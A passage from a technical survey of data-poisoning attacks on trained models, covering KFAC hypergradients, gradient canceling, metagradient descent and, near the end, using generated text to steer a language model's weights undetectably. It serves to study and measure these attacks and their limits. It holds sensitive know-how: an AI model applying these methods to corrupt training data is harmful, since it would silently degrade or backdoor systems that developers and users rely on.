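the attacker only has to invert the two small matrices. Applied to a vector $v$ arranged as a matrix $V$ with the shape of the layer's weights, the inverse gives $B^{-1} V A^{-1}$.

The approximation omits interactions between layers. It also drops the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's curvature and keeps only the part that comes from the loss at the outputs. The remaining matrix has no negative curvature but can be singular, so the method still needs damping.

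Liao and colleagues illustrate KFAC's advantage on a linear regression with 100 examples. As the number of weights grew from 10 to 500, the relative error of the inverse rose from 0.06% to 7.8% after ten steps of conjugate gradient, and from 0.1% to 30% after three steps. KFAC's error stayed at 0.76%. This test favors KFAC because KFAC's structure matches the true Hessian exactly for linear regression with squared error, but not for a deep network.

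They then reran the poisoning task at 3% poison, averaging over five runs. BOME, a third method in the comparison, uses only first derivatives.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Conjugate gradient | KFAC | BOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 2.78 (0.7 hours) | 5.40 (0.4 hours) | 2.22 (0.4 hours) |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.02% | 1.48 (7.3 hours) | 3.99 (3.2 hours) | 1.63 (3.0 hours) |
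| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 2.04 (21.5 hours) | 3.44 (6.2 hours) | 2.15 (5.9 hours) |

KFAC increased the damage to every model and took less time. The fully connected network's errors rose from 2% to 6%. On both networks, conjugate gradient did slightly less damage than BOME, so its partial information about curvature helped little.

Logistic regression's accuracy drop almost doubled too. The earlier optimized attacks had all stopped between 2.5 and 2.8 points because the attacks were limited, not because 3% poison could do no more damage to this model. Liao and colleagues took the smaller drops on the networks to mean that more complex models are less vulnerable, but changing the solver changed the fully connected network's drop by a factor of 2.7. Drops that depend this much on the attacker's method are a poor measure of a model's robustness. Their convolutional network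 was also trained on a different dataset from the other two models.

The improvement holds within their own setup, which differs from the 2022 one. Their generators start from random noise instead of real images, and their convolutional network was less accurate to begin with. In their rerun, conjugate gradient lowered the network's accuracy by 2.04 points, compared with 4.29 in the 2022 paper. KFAC lowered it by 3.44 points, still less than the 2022 figure. They didn't run the poisoning test on ResNet-18.

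Liao and colleagues also used KFAC to make unlearnable examples, altering every CIFAR-10 training image. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.36% to 42.33% with KFAC, and to 78.23% with conjugate gradient. A simpler method, which adds noise that makes the training images easier to fit, lowered accuracy to 32.71% in under half an hour without solving a bilevel problem. Accurate hypergradients matter less when the training set has no clean images to offset the poisoned ones.

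Neural tangent generalization attacks, which Yuan and Wu proposed in 2021, also perturb the whole training set. They avoid differentiating through training by replacing the network with a kernel model, which predicts by comparing each new input with the training inputs. A very wide network trained on squared error behaves almost like such a model. If $K$ holds the similarities between training examples, $K_{val}$ those between validation and training examples, and $y$ the training labels, then the predictions after training for time $t$, starting from zero, are

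$$K_{val}\,K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta K t}\big)\,y.$$

The attacker can differentiate this formula directly, without unrolling a training run or guessing the random seed. But the kernel stays fixed during training, while an ordinary network learns new features, so the formula describes a different learner from the victim.

### Choosing the bad weights first

Gradient canceling reverses the order of the problem. The attacker first picks harmful weights, then looks for poisons that make training stop at those weights. Lu and colleagues developed it in 2023 by extending the KKT attack, which targets convex models, to other losses and to deep networks.

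Lu and colleagues had reason to think that harmful weights weren't far from the clean ones. An attacker who can edit a trained model directly doesn't need poison and can search near the clean weights for ones that give bad predictions. They measured how far each method moved the weights, relative to the size of the clean weights. Total gradient descent ascent moved the convolutional network's weights by 0.74 and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points, while direct editing moved them by only 0.5 and lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The poison had moved the weights far enough to ruin the network, but in a fairly harmless direction.

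Let $\bar g_c(w)$ be the average gradient of the loss on clean examples at the target weights $w$, and $\bar g_p(w)$ the average on poisoned ones. With $\varepsilon$ poisoned points per clean one, the total training gradient is zero if

$$\bar g_c(w) + \varepsilon\,\bar g_p(w) = 0.$$

The attacker adjusts the poisoned images to minimize the length of the left-hand side. The target weights stay fixed, so the attacker doesn't need to train the model inside the loop or compute the inverse Hessian. Lu and colleagues call a target *poisoning reachable* if some permitted poisons satisfy the condition exactly.

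### How much poison a target requires

For many models, a small amount of poison can't satisfy this condition. Take logistic regression with two classes. If the clean data pull the target weights toward zero, the poisons have to push them outward just as hard. The outward push of one poisoned point is

$$\frac{t}{1+e^{t}},$$

where $t$ is the *margin*, which is positive when the target model classifies the point correctly and grows with its confidence. When $t$ is large, the model already fits the point and its gradient almost vanishes. When $t$ is negative, the point pulls inward. The push peaks at about 0.278, for a point that the target model gets right with 78% confidence. So the attacker needs at least

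$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{w\cdot \bar g_c(w)}{0.278}$$

poisoned points per clean one, and none of this depends on how cleverly they choose the images. If the numerator is negative, any positive amount of poison can be enough, provided the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Squared error has no such cap. In the ten-point example, a single poisoned point placed far enough away can move the trained weight to any value. Lu and colleagues show that, for least-squares regression, any target is poisoning reachable with any positive amount of poison, again assuming unlimited inputs.

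The threshold depends on the weights as well as the predicted labels. In one example, three clean points are labeled positive, positive and negative, and the trained model gives each point a two-thirds chance of being positive. Doubling the model's weights raises this to 80% without changing any predicted label. Training on the clean points already produces the original weights, so reaching them takes no poison, but reaching the doubled weights takes at least 0.67 poisoned points per clean point.

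An attacker can exploit this by choosing a less confident target. When Lu and colleagues halved the target weights for logistic regression on MNIST, the threshold fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage from 3% poison rose from 23 to 44 points.

With more than two classes, the proven minimum is lower. For the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, it is about a quarter of the value given by the two-class formula. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class value because it predicted their results better. For a network, the proven minimum is derived from the last layer alone, so meeting it is necessary but may not be sufficient.

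### Results at 3% poison

The table compares gradient canceling with total gradient descent ascent and with an indiscriminate version of gradient matching. The last column shows results when the poisoned pixels are limited to the range found in clean images, a restriction Lu and colleagues tested only on MNIST.

| Victim | Total gradient descent ascent | Gradient matching | Gradient canceling | Gradient canceling, limited pixels |
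|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 3.33 | 22.97 | 11.28 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.50 | 2.82 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 2.01 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 6.01 | 13.73 | – |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 5.53 | 13.22 | – |

The pixel limit roughly halves the damage on MNIST. The ResNet experiments had no such limit, so their figures probably overstate the damage a realistic attacker could do. When Engstrom and colleagues retested gradient canceling on CIFAR-10 in 2025 with valid pixels, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

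Even with the limit, gradient canceling did five times as much damage to the MNIST convolutional network as the 2022 attack. This comparison supports Lu and colleagues' conclusion that existing attacks were under-optimized. A defense called Sever, which removes training points with unusual gradients, reduced the drop only from 5.87 to 4.36 points.

All the targets in the table have proven thresholds well above 3%, so 3% poison could not reach any of them exactly. The poisons still did a lot of harm, because canceling part of the gradient can push training toward bad weights without making it stop at the target. With about one poisoned image per clean one, close to the two-class threshold, the convolutional network lost 23.8 points, almost as many as it had lost to direct editing. The threshold therefore determines which weights an attacker can't produce exactly, but it doesn't limit the total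 damage, since a different target with a lower threshold might be just as harmful.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) describes networks as significantly more robust than linear models. The limited-pixel results support this if the damage is measured in percentage points of accuracy, since logistic regression lost 11.28 points and the convolutional network lost 5.87. But the network's errors rose almost eightfold, while logistic regression's rose by a factor of 2.5, so someone who relies on the network's 99% accuracy would have little reason to call it robust.

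### Zero gradient and the end of training

When logistic regression has a unique solution, making the gradient zero at the target parameters guarantees that training ends there. In an experiment on 200 two-dimensional points, Lu and colleagues reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% whenever the amount of poison reached the threshold, but failed to do so below it.

A network can have zero gradient at weights that training would never reach. Take the tiny network that multiplies its input by $ab$. Trained on the input 1 with correct answer 1, its loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, and the gradient is

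$$\big((ab-1)\,b,\;(ab-1)\,a\big).$$

At $a = b = 0$ the gradient is zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. This useless model is reachable with no poison by the definition above, but it is a saddle point. Training from $a = b = 0.1$ moves both weights up to 1 and fits the example perfectly. Only a run that starts exactly on the line $b = -a$ would converge to the saddle, and random initial weights almost never lie on that line.

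Even if the target is a true minimum, training may reach a different one, possibly one that classifies clean test images well. The canceling condition applies to the gradient only at the target, so it doesn't account for the path from the victim's starting weights. Lu and colleagues mention that one could add requirements on curvature or stability to the definition, but their attack doesn't impose them.

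Training on random batches also disrupts the cancellation. With 3% poison, the average poisoned gradient has to be 33 times as long as the average clean one to cancel it. A batch of 128 images contains about four poisons, but the number commonly varies by two in either direction, so the gradients cancel only very roughly at any single step. The resulting errors move the weights even if the full gradient is exactly zero, and the weights may drift away from a narrow minimum.

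Lu and colleagues tested their poisons by retraining every victim from random weights, using the same seed for all the attacks, so the large drops in the table don't depend on placing the victim near the target. They don't specify whether the clean model they used to build the target also started from that seed. If it did, the victim would follow a path similar to the clean model's, which ended near the target, and the test would be easier than a real attack. They also report only the loss of accuracy, not how close the retrained weights came to the target, so a victim may have reached different weights that also perform badly.

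## Metagradient descent and smoother training

Gradient canceling avoids the hypergradient, but the attacker has to guess in advance which harmful weights to aim for. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues found a way to compute the hypergradient exactly for a full training run. The result was often useless, so they changed the training procedure until the hypergradient became useful. They used the resulting method, *metagradient descent*, to select training data and tune learning rates as well as to poison a network.

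### Recomputing the weights instead of storing them

Ordinary checkpointing saves the weights from some training steps and recomputes the rest. The new algorithm, REPLAY, also saves new checkpoints whenever it reruns the training between two existing ones, and repeats this over shorter and shorter stretches until it reaches single steps.

Suppose training takes eight steps. During the first run, the attacker saves the initial weights and the weights after step 4. To differentiate through step 8, they need the weights after step 7, so they start from the weights saved after step 4 and rerun steps 5 to 7, saving the weights after step 6 on the way. They use those weights to differentiate through step 7. For step 6, they rerun only step 5. They then treat the first half of the run in the same way. In total they rerun eight steps, equal to one extra training run, and never hold more than four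 sets of weights at once.

In general, the attacker divides each stretch into $k$ parts. A run of $T$ steps then requires storing at most about $k\log_k T$ sets of weights at once, and at most about $1+\log_k T$ training runs' worth of computation. For the 78,000-step ResNet-18 run described earlier, $k = 16$ would require about 65 sets of weights, or 2.9 gigabytes, and five training runs' worth of computation. One level of checkpoints needed 24 gigabytes of storage, and storing every step needed 3.4 terabytes. With $k = 2$, storage falls to 1.4 gigabytes, but the bound on computation rises to 17 training runs.

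The backward pass adds to the computation because each training step already contains a gradient calculation. Going backward through the step means differentiating that gradient, which takes several times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

REPLAY recovers the original weights by rerunning training forward, whereas the back-gradient attack of 2017 ran training in reverse and recovered them only approximately. The reruns must use the same batches and random choices as the original run, or the attacker would be differentiating a mixture of different runs. For 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, one backward pass gives the derivatives for about three million pixel values.

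### An exact derivative that misleads

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the hypergradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization. So approximation was only part of the earlier attackers' problem, and they could have failed even with exact hypergradients.

Infinite values can arise in at least two ways. First, if a derivative grows by 10% per step, as it can where the loss has negative curvature, it exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 930 steps. Second, the training procedure may contain an operation with an infinite derivative. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each update by the square root of a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. The derivative of $\sqrt{v}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$, which is 500,000 at $v = 10^{-12}$ and infinite at zero. Ilyas and Engstrom add a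 small constant under the root in Adam, which keeps this derivative finite.

A finite derivative can be just as unhelpful. Consider the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

It rises by about 1 for each unit of $x$. The sine term never adds or subtracts more than 0.01, so on a graph from 0 to 10 the function looks like a straight line. But its derivative is

$$f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x),$$

which swings between $-9$ and 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. Someone who wants to increase $f$ and follows the exact derivative will therefore start in the wrong direction almost half the time.

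With very small steps, gradient ascent from $x = 0$ climbs the first ripple and stops at about $x = 0.0017$, where $f$ is 0.012, compared with about 1.01 at $x = 1$. Larger steps escape the ripple, but their direction and length depend mostly on where in a ripple each one starts. The slope at a random point has a standard deviation of about 7, so estimating the underlying slope of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 requires averaging about 200 samples. Comparing $f(x+0.1)$ with $f(x)$ gives a slope between 0.8 and 1.2 for any $x$.

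For an attacker, $x$ is a pixel of a poisoned image and $f$ is the victim's loss on held-out data after training. The attacker wants to know how $f$ changes when the pixel changes by several shades, but the derivative describes the effect of a change far smaller than one shade. Measuring the effect of the larger change directly would take a separate training run for each of three million pixels.

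Metz and colleagues had averaged over ripples of this kind, whereas Engstrom and colleagues looked for training procedures that have fewer of them. If the ripple in the example were 0.0001 high instead of 0.01, the slope would stay between 0.9 and 1.1, and the exact derivative would be a good guide.

### Testing smoothness with three training runs

To find such procedures, they needed to measure how steadily the trained weights respond to small changes in the data. They call this property *metasmoothness*, and testing it requires no hypergradients.

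Let $A(z)$ be the weights that training produces from data $z$, with the seed fixed. The researcher picks a direction $v$ for altering the data and a small step $h$, then trains three models, on $z$, $z+hv$ and $z+2hv$. A weight that rose after the first shift should usually rise again after the second if training responds smoothly, but may well fall if the response is jagged.

The score is a weighted average over all the weights in the model:

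$$S = \sum_j \frac{d_j}{\sum_i d_i}\;\mathrm{sign}\big(A_j(z+hv)-A_j(z)\big)\;\mathrm{sign}\big(A_j(z+2hv)-A_j(z+hv)\big),$$

where $d_j = |A_j(z+2hv)-A_j(z)|$ is the total distance that weight $j$ moved. A weight contributes positively if both moves went the same way and negatively if they went opposite ways, and weights that moved further count for more. For example, suppose a model has two weights. One goes from 0 to 0.3 to 0.5, and the other goes from 0 to 0.2 and back to 0.1. The score is $(0.5 - 0.1)/0.6$, or about 0.67.

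A score of 1 means every weight kept moving in the same direction. If the three runs ended at unrelated weights, the agreements and disagreements would roughly cancel and the score would be close to 0.

The score depends on the size of the shift. Treat $f(x)$ from the previous example as a single trained weight. With $h = 0.1$, the function rises at both steps from any starting point, so the score is 1, even though the exact derivative is useless. With $h = 0.002$ and a start at $x = 0$, the function rises to 0.011 and then falls to $-0.004$, so the score is $-1$. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that hypergradients will work, because the test can miss ripples much narrower than the shift. Only experiments can show whether the score is a useful guide for real networks.

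### Making a network smoother

Engstrom and colleagues computed the score for many ways of training a ResNet-9, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10. The score consistently rose when they made the layers wider, placed batch normalization (which rescales the values inside a network) before the activation functions instead of after them, or scaled down the network's outputs.

The last change probably helps by reducing curvature. Halving the outputs also halves how far a given weight change moves them, so the loss tends to curve less along each direction. Lower curvature keeps training away from the limit of $2/\eta$, beyond which derivatives grow at every step. In a wider network, each weight has to move less to fit the data, which also makes the response closer to linear.

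These changes lowered accuracy slightly. The smoother procedure used for the poisoning experiment reached 92.4% on clean data, compared with 92.8% for a standard one. An ordinary user might not notice the difference, but would have no reason to choose the smoother procedure.

They then checked whether the score predicted how well hypergradients could raise the validation loss under different training procedures. The smoother the procedure by their measure, the more effectively the hypergradients raised the loss. This result connects the three-run test to poisoning, but it comes from variants of one small network on one dataset, so the score might be a poorer guide elsewhere. The smoother networks may have been easier to poison, not just easier to optimize against, and this experiment can't separate the two.

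### Poisoning the smoother network

In the main attack, the attacker could alter 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. The pixel values had to remain valid, but the changes could be large. The paper's text gives 12 training epochs, while its list of settings gives 18.

At each step of the search, the attacker trains a new network from random initial weights on a reshuffled training set that includes the current poisons. The attacker then uses REPLAY to compute the hypergradient of the loss on held-out images and adjusts the poisoned images to increase that loss.

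The network's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, so its error rate almost tripled. On 10,000 test images, that is about 1,440 extra mistakes, or more than one for each image the attacker altered. The added error was almost six times the poison fraction, well above Suya and colleagues' standard for an effective attack.

Drawing a new seed at every step matters because hypergradients from single runs can point in opposite directions. In the earlier two-weight example with the training example $(1,t)$, the derivative of the held-out loss at $t = 0$ is $+1$ for victims that start at $(2,0)$ and $-3$ for those that start at $(-2,0)$. An attacker who picks one of these starts at random for each step moves $t$ the wrong way half the time, but the steps in the right direction are three times as large, so $t$ drifts downward and the average loss rises.

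MetaPoison averaged over 24 networks at every update, but followed each of them for only two training steps. Metagradient descent uses one new network per update and follows it through the whole training run, so it averages over networks across successive updates. Each new network is also a fair test of the current poisons, because its seed wasn't used to choose them. The drop to 78% therefore can't come from harmful information left in a surrogate's weights, as it could with a warm start.

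### How large the improvement is

Engstrom and colleagues also tested gradient canceling, the strongest earlier attack, under the same limit on pixel values. It lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the drop from the new attack was more than 14 times as large in this test.

The gap is smaller in the published figures. Without a limit on pixel values, gradient canceling had lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points, nearly as much as the 14.4 points here. A pixel limit had only halved the damage on MNIST, whereas the damage nearly disappeared in the CIFAR-10 retest. The network and the amount of poison were also different, and some of the reduction in damage could come from the rerun itself, since researchers may not tune a rival's method as carefully as its inventors did.

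In 2022, total gradient descent ascent lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points, using slightly more poison than the new attack. The new attack did 2.6 times as much damage, though on a different network. Even by the least favorable of these comparisons, it is a large improvement for an attacker restricted to valid images.

### A victim with a standard training procedure

The main result has an obvious weakness. The researchers modified the network's training to make it easier to differentiate, and this might also have made the network more vulnerable to the poisons optimized against it.

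To check this, Engstrom and colleagues put the same poisons into the training set of a standard, less smooth procedure. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so the network made 2.4 times as many errors as it would have if trained on clean data. About 70% of the damage carried over from the smoother procedure.

Earlier attacks had reduced accuracy only slightly, which could have meant either that the learner was robust or that the search for poisons was poor. In this experiment, the attacker alters one image in 40, and an ordinary deep network loses 10 points of accuracy. So at least for this network, dataset and budget, the earlier drops were small largely because attackers failed to find harmful poisons that existed.

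It also shows that non-smooth training offers little protection against poisoning. Small fluctuations in the loss can obscure which changes would make a poison more harmful, but an attacker can optimize the poison on a smoother version of the model and then use it against the original.

The remaining four-point difference may arise because the smoother network is somewhat more vulnerable, or because the poisons fit its training procedure too closely. Separating these explanations would require an equally strong attack optimized directly on the standard procedure, which the useless hypergradients prevent.

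### What the attacker needed

The attacker in this experiment had the training data, the architecture and most of the training settings, and lacked only the victim's random seed and, in the second test, the exact training procedure. The change from a smoother to a standard procedure was also moderate. Engstrom and colleagues made the poisons for ResNet-9 networks and tested them only on that architecture. Gradient matching lost most of its effectiveness when poisons made on ResNet-18 were used against a VGG11, so success on a new seed and a similar procedure is weak evidence that an attack will work on an unfamiliar network.

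Training was also short, lasting 12 or 18 epochs, compared with 200 for the victims in the MetaPoison experiments. He and colleagues attributed gradient matching's lower success in their tests to longer training. A longer run could weaken the 2025 poisons in the same way, or it could give the network more time to fit them. Derivatives would also have more steps in which to grow, so a longer run might need an even smoother procedure.

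The victim also did not try to filter the data. Images altered with no limit except the valid pixel range may look strange, so a person or a program might remove them.

The search also requires a lot of computation, because each update to the poisons needs a training run and a backward pass through it. If one update takes five times as much computation as training, a search of 100 updates takes as much as 500 training runs. For a 12-epoch run on CIFAR-10, that is about 6,000 epochs, less than the nearly 9,000 that Geiping and colleagues estimated for MetaPoison. For a model that takes a week to train, the same search on the same hardware would take almost ten years.

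As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the poisoning result, a defense designed for it, or a version of it on ImageNet. The experiment shows that this network was much more vulnerable than earlier attacks had suggested, but it included no convex model, so it doesn't measure how the network compares with logistic regression under an equally good search.

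### Crafted images that carry over to larger networks

The closest test of transfer between architectures comes from research on privacy. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used hypergradients to craft *canaries*, training examples that an auditor inserts to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. The auditor adds a random half of the canaries to the training set, then estimates the leakage from how often they can correctly guess, using the finished model, which canaries were added.

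The canaries' pixels were optimized on a ResNet-9 trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but the canaries still worked on larger networks, Wide ResNets, trained with a privacy-protecting method called DP-SGD. DP-SGD limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update, both of which should reduce the influence of a crafted image. In some settings, the optimized canaries more than doubled the leakage that the audit could demonstrate, compared with standard canaries.

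So images crafted with hypergradients on a small network can affect a larger one with a different training procedure. Success with canaries makes it more plausible that poisons would transfer too, but it doesn't show how much they would reduce accuracy. A canary only has to have a detectable effect, typically a lower loss on that same image, while a poison has to change predictions on thousands of images the attacker has never seen.

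*Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that poisons also still worked on networks trained with new seeds in a very different setting. A defender alters a physical system's signals so that an intruder who trains a model on them learns the system's behavior badly. The defender computed gradients on 30 small networks and tested the altered data on 30 new ones with independent seeds. The alterations did more harm than random noise of the same strength, and they kept most of their effect when concentrated on a small share of the samples. Because these are small models of physical signals, the result is better evidence for the value of averaging over networks than for how poisons affect large image classifiers.

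Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also continued to use hypergradients for poisoning in 2026, on regression models. Their search resets the weights before each poison update and differentiates through the training steps that follow. This cold start is computationally feasible when the model is small.

### Hypergradients for language models

Most later work at larger scale uses hypergradients to improve training. In *DataRater* (2025), Calian, Farquhar and colleagues used them to learn which training data are valuable, and *GUILD* (2026) used REPLAY to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a robot's later performance. The mathematics is the same as for poisoning with the sign reversed, so these projects are also evidence of whether the derivatives are useful on larger models.

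*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) applied metagradient descent to reward models, which score a language model's answers according to what people prefer. The method gives each training example an adjustable weight. With about 155,000 human preference judgments, it lowered the loss on held-out science, math and coding questions to 0.578, which is 15% lower than with equal weights. The best method that only selects a subset of the data reached 0.619.

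The researchers describe solving the full problem as computationally infeasible, so they approximated it. They divided training into as many as 20 segments and updated the example weights after differentiating through each one. They also used a formula to set the weights from each example's features, which gave them fewer values to adjust and let them weight new data. Weights learned with a small model also helped train a substantially larger one.

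When Driss and colleagues cut training into segments of only a step or so, performance fell significantly, which they suggest may explain some earlier negative results with hypergradients. Their finding supports the concern that short unrolls miss slow effects. MetaPoison's tests of up to twelve steps couldn't settle that concern.

Text adds a difficulty for attackers, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by training a language model to write the data. The generator paraphrases Wikipedia articles, and a second model, the target, trains on the paraphrases. The hypergradient with respect to each paraphrase's weight measures whether more of that text would push the target toward a chosen property. The generator receives this value as its reward, so it gradually learns to write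 text that has the desired effect.

In one experiment, the property was a scannable QR code in a small patch of the target's weights. The target, an older language model called GPT-2, trained for 96 steps on 98,304 paraphrases. After 200 rounds, training on the generator's text changed the weights in a pattern that formed the code. In a scaled-down version with a 42-pixel image, the paraphrases still looked normal, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect them.

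That smaller experiment also tested which parts of the calculation mattered. Only hypergradients taken through all 96 steps, with Adam as the optimizer, produced a perfect copy of the image, and only on the second attempt. The method failed when the calculation used plain stochastic gradient descent. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the hypergradient reduces to the inner product of the training gradient and the target's gradient, the quantity that gradient matching is based on. That approximation was too crude for these tasks, though a single step with Adam was enough to teach the generator to write in another language when the target property was a low loss on text in that language.

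Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the same control for subtle data poisoning. Their experiments don't show that an attacker with a small share of the data could do it, because everything the target trained on in that phase came from the generator. This is again the $\lambda = 1$ case, with no clean examples to pull the weights back. The 200 rounds for the QR code also used almost 20 million paraphrases, and the target was tiny by 2026 standards.
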